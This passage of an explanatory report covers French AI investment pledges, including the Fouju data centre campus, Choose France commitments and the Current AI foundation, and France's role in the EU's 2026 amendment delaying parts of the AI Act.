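The Fouju campus is a partnership between MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia. It would eventually have eleven data centres and a training centre on 70 hectares. Campus IA estimated the full cost at about €50 billion, including servers and chips, and the first phase at about €8 billion. The money was to come from shareholders, fundraising at key stages and bank loans, with data centre operators and other companies making some of the investments. The "Emirati €50 billion" is therefore closer to the estimated cost of the finished campus than to a sum Abu Dhabi had set aside.

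Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline from the local authority, gives the main steps:

- In January 2026, Campus IA signed a contract with RTE for an accelerated grid connection.
- In June, Mistral became the first customer, reserving up to 200 MW.
- On 29 July, the state's local representative issued environmental permits for the first three data centres and the substation.
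- On 28 August, the developer received the building permit for the first phase.

Work on that phase was due to start in September 2026, with the first three data centres opening in early 2028. Archaeologists were to keep digging on 15 hectares of the site until the end of 2026. Eiffage's *Campus AI* (2026) announced a contract worth more than €120 million for the substation, roads and other shared works. The order is firm but amounts to only about 1.5 per cent of the first phase's cost.

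Environmental groups have brought six legal challenges against the project, according to Le Fil IA's *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens pourrait* (2026), which summarises a 30 November Le Monde article. Bloomberg reported in June that the Emirati project's planned capacity had doubled to 3 GW, but Le Fil IA's summary still gives a capacity of up to 1.4 GW for Fouju itself. MGX and Bpifrance were also looking for a second site.

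Fluidstack had planned to open its supercomputer in 2026, but in March of that year it withdrew from Le Bosquel and from a project south of Paris with Mistral and the developer Eclairion. The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026) reported that the company was turning to the United States, where it had a $50 billion agreement to build data centres for Anthropic. It left Le Bosquel even though the site already had priority for a fast grid connection. The authorities reopened the site to other bidders but had not chosen a replacement when the withdrawal became public.

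Brookfield, by contrast, raised its pledge from €20 billion to €30 billion in June 2026. The pledge covers the site near Cambrai and a new one at Escaudain, also in the north.

The government published its own count in January 2026 in *Rencontres des Centres de données* (Ministère de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique, 2026). Developers had secured 26 of the 63 sites that the state considered suitable. They were seeking 28.6 GW of power in all, of which 5.8 GW had both a site and a commitment to connect it. These figures include projects announced after the summit, but they predate Fluidstack's departure and do not show how much capacity was in service.

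France had about 1.5 GW of data centre capacity of every kind in mid-2026, according to a Schneider Electric estimate reported by AI Directory. The 28.6 GW that developers were seeking would use about 250 terawatt-hours a year at full power, nearly three times France's record electricity exports. Developers often apply for more power than they end up using, but Macron's argument that France has electricity to spare holds for the original pledges and not for everything companies have since requested.

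### Later pledges

The French government has announced further investments at Choose France, its regular event for investors, and these are easy to confuse with the €109 billion. The June 2026 event brought more than €110 billion in AI and data centre pledges, according to *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026). Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit* gave a total of €93 billion across all sectors. The difference probably comes from SoftBank, which made an initial commitment of €45 billion but spoke of as much as €75 billion.

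SoftBank's first €45 billion would pay for 3.1 GW of a planned 5 GW, at three sites in northern France by 2031. ActuIA classifies the €75 billion as conditional, and Bloomberg questioned whether SoftBank could finance its many AI commitments. Chang reported warnings from officials and investors that grid limits and permits could delay the June projects. A new president will take office in 2027, before most of those projects could open. Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026) reported that another Choose France round in November 2026 included more data centres and cloud projects.

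None of this money belongs in the February 2025 total. Only €10 billion of Brookfield's €30 billion is new investment, because the other €20 billion was part of the original sum.

### Current AI

Current AI, the public-private foundation launched at the summit, pays for things that anyone can use, such as high-quality datasets, open-source software and shared infrastructure. Chappaz told deputies that it would fund high-impact projects and the tools needed to build open AI models. Finland, Germany, Switzerland, Slovenia, Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria backed it alongside France. Philanthropies such as the Omidyar Group and the McGovern Foundation also support it, as do companies such as Salesforce.

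Current AI started with $400 million in commitments from several governments, foundations and companies. Chappaz gave the figure as €400 million, but it was announced in dollars and was worth about €388 million at the time. The initial commitments were 16 per cent of the $2.5 billion the founders aimed to reach over five years. Current AI has since formed a partnership with Sakana AI, a Tokyo AI company.

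Of the summit's funding, the foundation comes closest to answering Le Gall's concern, because a French hospital or ministry can run an open model without depending on the company that made it. But the first phase at Fouju alone would cost about twenty times Current AI's starting money. The foundation can help pay for open data and software, but most of the computers that run them will belong to the investors Le Gall was worried about.

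## What did Chappaz and France want changed in the EU's AI Act?

As minister, Clara Chappaz defended the AI Act and promised to apply it in a way that favoured innovation. On 18 November 2025, six weeks after she left office, Anne Le Hénanff, who by then held the post, announced that France backed a one-year delay to part of the Act.

### How the Act works

The Act sets duties according to how risky each use of AI is. It bans a few practices and puts its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems, whose suppliers must manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight.

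A system can be high-risk in two ways, according to *L'omnibus numérique européen*, a report for the French Senate (Morin-Desailly and Daniel, 2026). It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device. Or it can serve a purpose in a sensitive area that the Act lists, including education, biometrics, policing and justice. *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025) gives the examples of analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications.

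The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, Gemini and Mistral's models. These rules apply to the company that supplies the model, however its customers use it. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 13 independent experts drafted a voluntary code to help companies comply.

The rules start at different times, and an amendment in 2026 moved some of the dates.

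| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged, but with new bans added |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, enforced a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as sorting CVs | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

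The dispute over these dates was mostly about technical standards. The Act sets out in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve, and European standards bodies work out the detail. A company that follows their standards can presume it meets the matching legal requirement. Without those standards, a company has to interpret the law itself and may have to redo the work later.

The standards came late. Denmark, which then chaired meetings of EU ministers, confirmed the delay in a note of 23 September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. Some countries had also not yet chosen an authority to enforce the Act. Morin-Desailly and Daniel write that France already thought the timetable would be hard to keep while the Act was being negotiated.

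### The French position in early 2025

Macron told the Paris summit that "we will simplify" and "we have to resynchronise with the rest of the world", according to Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit*. He promised a "Notre-Dame approach" to data centres and market authorisations, a reference to the special rules that let builders restore the cathedral in record time.

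DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) took Macron's words as a sign that EU leaders now cared more about competition than safety. That is a fair reading of the summit's mood, but it reveals little about the AI Act. In the longer quotation in Kowatek's *Macron urges Europe to simplify its regulations*, he wanted to synchronise "in terms of transmission, in terms of permitting" and authorisation, so he was thinking at least partly of power lines and building permits, and he named no duty in the Act that he wanted to remove.

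On 18 March, Chappaz told the foreign affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale that the Act could help European companies compete because it put everyone under the same rules. She said its focus on how AI is used had been France's position in the negotiations. But she warned that the law must not slow innovation, and promised that France would apply it in a "balanced" way.

This promise concerned how France would apply the law and did not involve changing its text. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so a French minister cannot remove a duty or change a date on her own, but she can influence guidance, support for companies and how national authorities work.

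Arnaud Le Gall, the La France insoumise deputy who had attacked the €109 billion plan, accused France of pushing to weaken European rules. He said the EU had given way in 2023 and 2024 to the large American technology companies and to Mistral. Chappaz repeated her point about uses and did not respond to the lobbying charge.

In the same answer, Chappaz defended the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and then replied to Vance that companies in Europe must follow European rules. She said the Act made platforms answer for illegal content without judging whether content was good or bad. She wanted lighter regulation of innovation, but not exemptions for American platforms.

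### Training data and authors' rights

Chappaz accepted firmer rules on the works companies use to train their models. On 2 June 2025, she and the culture minister, Rachida Dati, opened a consultation between AI developers and the cultural sector. She told creators that she was AI's minister, not its ambassador. In her speech, *Lancement concertation IA et culture* (Chappaz, 2025), she called the AI Act "pioneering, ambitious, demanding" and said that pay for creators and respect for copyright were at the heart of the talks.

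Marc Bourreau and Maxime Boutron led the talks, which covered four subjects:

- access to cultural data
- business models and licences
- opt-outs, by which authors can refuse to let companies use their work for training
- ways to pay authors fairly

Authors can make little use of an opt-out or a right to payment if they cannot find out whether a company has used their work. The AI Act therefore requires suppliers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Chappaz had told deputies in March that the government was closely following the Commission's work on a template for these summaries, which would let authors exercise their rights.

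That duty applies to whoever makes the model, before anyone uses it. Chappaz's support for it fits poorly with her principle that the law should govern only uses, and suggests that she applied the principle less strictly when French authors stood to gain.

She also promised developers a secure legal framework for access to cultural data, and said it had to respect their trade secrets. A detailed summary helps authors but may reveal to competitors how a company built its model. She left the balance between authors' interests and trade secrets to the consultation. The government had also set aside €80 million for cultural projects involving AI.

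Dati took a harder line. According to the Ministère de la Culture, she said that any use of a protected work, including in AI, required permission and payment. She also claimed two French successes in the code of practice for general-purpose models: a statement that following the code does not replace compliance with copyright law, and a ban on training on pirate sites. The European Commission told the French Senate that France had been closely involved in preparing the code, as had every other member state, so it is hard to know how much of the wording came from France.

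The consultation's findings were due to reach Dati in November 2025, after Chappaz had left. On 8 April 2026 the Senate adopted a bill that would presume AI companies had used cultural works, shifting the burden of proof from authors to companies.

### The push to stop the clock

In Luxembourg on 6 June, Poland, which chaired meetings of EU ministers in the first half of 2025, raised the idea of a pause. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation* reported that Dariusz Standerski, the Polish digital affairs secretary, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism for parts of the Act. Czechia wanted a two-year delay for everything not yet in force. *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Germany was open to an extension. Spain's minister, Óscar López, supported simpler rules but opposed deregulation. "It's not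 about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks," he said, according to Andrews in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of digital policy, said at the meeting that the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were not ready.

On 3 July, 46 chief executives called for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, according to *EU Rules for General-Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025). Their group had started on the sidelines of the Paris summit, according to ActuIA's *Stop the Clock*, and the signatories included Carrefour, BNP Paribas, TotalEnergies, Airbus and Mistral. Some of the companies that France most wanted to help were asking for a much longer delay than France later backed.

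The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* that Virkkunen still opposed a delay on 23 September. But the Commission was also considering a pause of six or twelve months only for high-risk systems, according to a Politico story cited in IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting*.

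Chappaz's view on a delay is unclear. Andrews's account of the June meeting does not mention France. When Le Hénanff backed a pause in November, CADE Project's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* called it a "shift" and said Sweden and Czechia had been arguing for a pause for months. This suggests that France had not campaigned openly for a delay while Chappaz was minister, although she may have favoured one. Her view of the code of practice is also uncertain, since her March remarks were about the data summaries and Dati, not Chappaz, claimed credit for the code.

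### Was a delay justified?

Supporters of a delay argued that companies could not prepare properly for rules whose technical details did not exist. CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Alphabet, Apple and Meta, wanted implementation suspended until the necessary standards existed, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*. The group said this would give developers legal certainty.

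On 9 July, 43 associations urged the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act. They included EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, and BEUC, which represents consumer organisations. Stieffatre reported in *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* that the associations saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work. They warned that even limited changes could weaken fundamental rights and undermine legal certainty, which CCIA hoped to gain.

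Missing standards left companies uncertain, but so did months of talk about a pause. Virkkunen said in June that the debate had made companies less willing to prepare. Kai Zenner, who runs the office of a German member of the European Parliament, said his boss had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short. He still thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to look as though it gave up its plans at the first opposition. Michael McNamara, an Irish member, found a delay acceptable but feared that a long one would make the Act lose momentum.

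The case for delay was good for high-risk systems, where missing standards were an obstacle. Morin-Desailly and Daniel, who criticized much of the later reform, agreed that a delay had become necessary. The case for delay was weaker for general-purpose models. The experts delivered the code on 10 July, a week after the chief executives' letter. This left companies only about three weeks before the rules began, but the Commission would not enforce them for another year.

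### What France got

Le Hénanff presented the French position at a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin. She wanted a 12-month delay for high-risk systems, and Brandstätter (2025) reported in *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime* that Germany also supported this. "The AI Act now comes with too many uncertainties," Le Hénanff said, arguing that Europe should not hold its companies back while the United States and China were ahead. Chappaz had raised the same concern about innovation in March but had not asked for a new date.

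The following day, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, its package to simplify EU digital law. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would have taken effect once standards and guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. France argued for fixed dates so that companies would know when they had to be ready, and the member states and Parliament agreed.

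The European Parliament approved the AI part of the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

France got the 12-month delay it had asked for on AI in products. The delay for high-risk uses such as sorting CVs was 16 months. The chief executives got less than the two years they had sought, and no delay for general-purpose models.

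France had less success with its wider plans. In January 2026 it tried to separate the urgent delay from the other amendments to give negotiators time for deeper reform (Bertuzzi, 2026, *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes*). Other governments were sceptical, and the final law kept the two together. Many start-ups may not have wanted deeper reform. France Digitale, which represents 2,000 technology companies, told the Senate that its members had not particularly expected new measures beyond the delay and had already begun preparing for the Act.

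France also wanted some rules to stay on schedule or become stricter. It opposed delaying the requirement to mark AI-generated content, but Morin-Desailly and Daniel reported that negotiators had postponed it by four months, to 2 December 2026. They thought the delay would harm authors and the public. France was among the governments that proposed banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and the final law bans both.

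The amendment changed rules as well as dates, as the 43 associations had feared. It gives companies with up to 750 employees some of the relief already available to smaller ones, and it narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as high-risk automatically if its failure would not endanger health or safety. The European Parliament and Council maintain in *Train de mesures omnibus numérique sur l'IA* (2026) that the changes do not lower the level of protection. The Commission had not published an impact assessment that would have let others check this.

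Machinery is the clearest test of that assurance. The amendment exempts machines from the directly applicable high-risk rules, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into separate law on machinery. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. It argues that manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but that standards cannot give workers protections the law does not guarantee.
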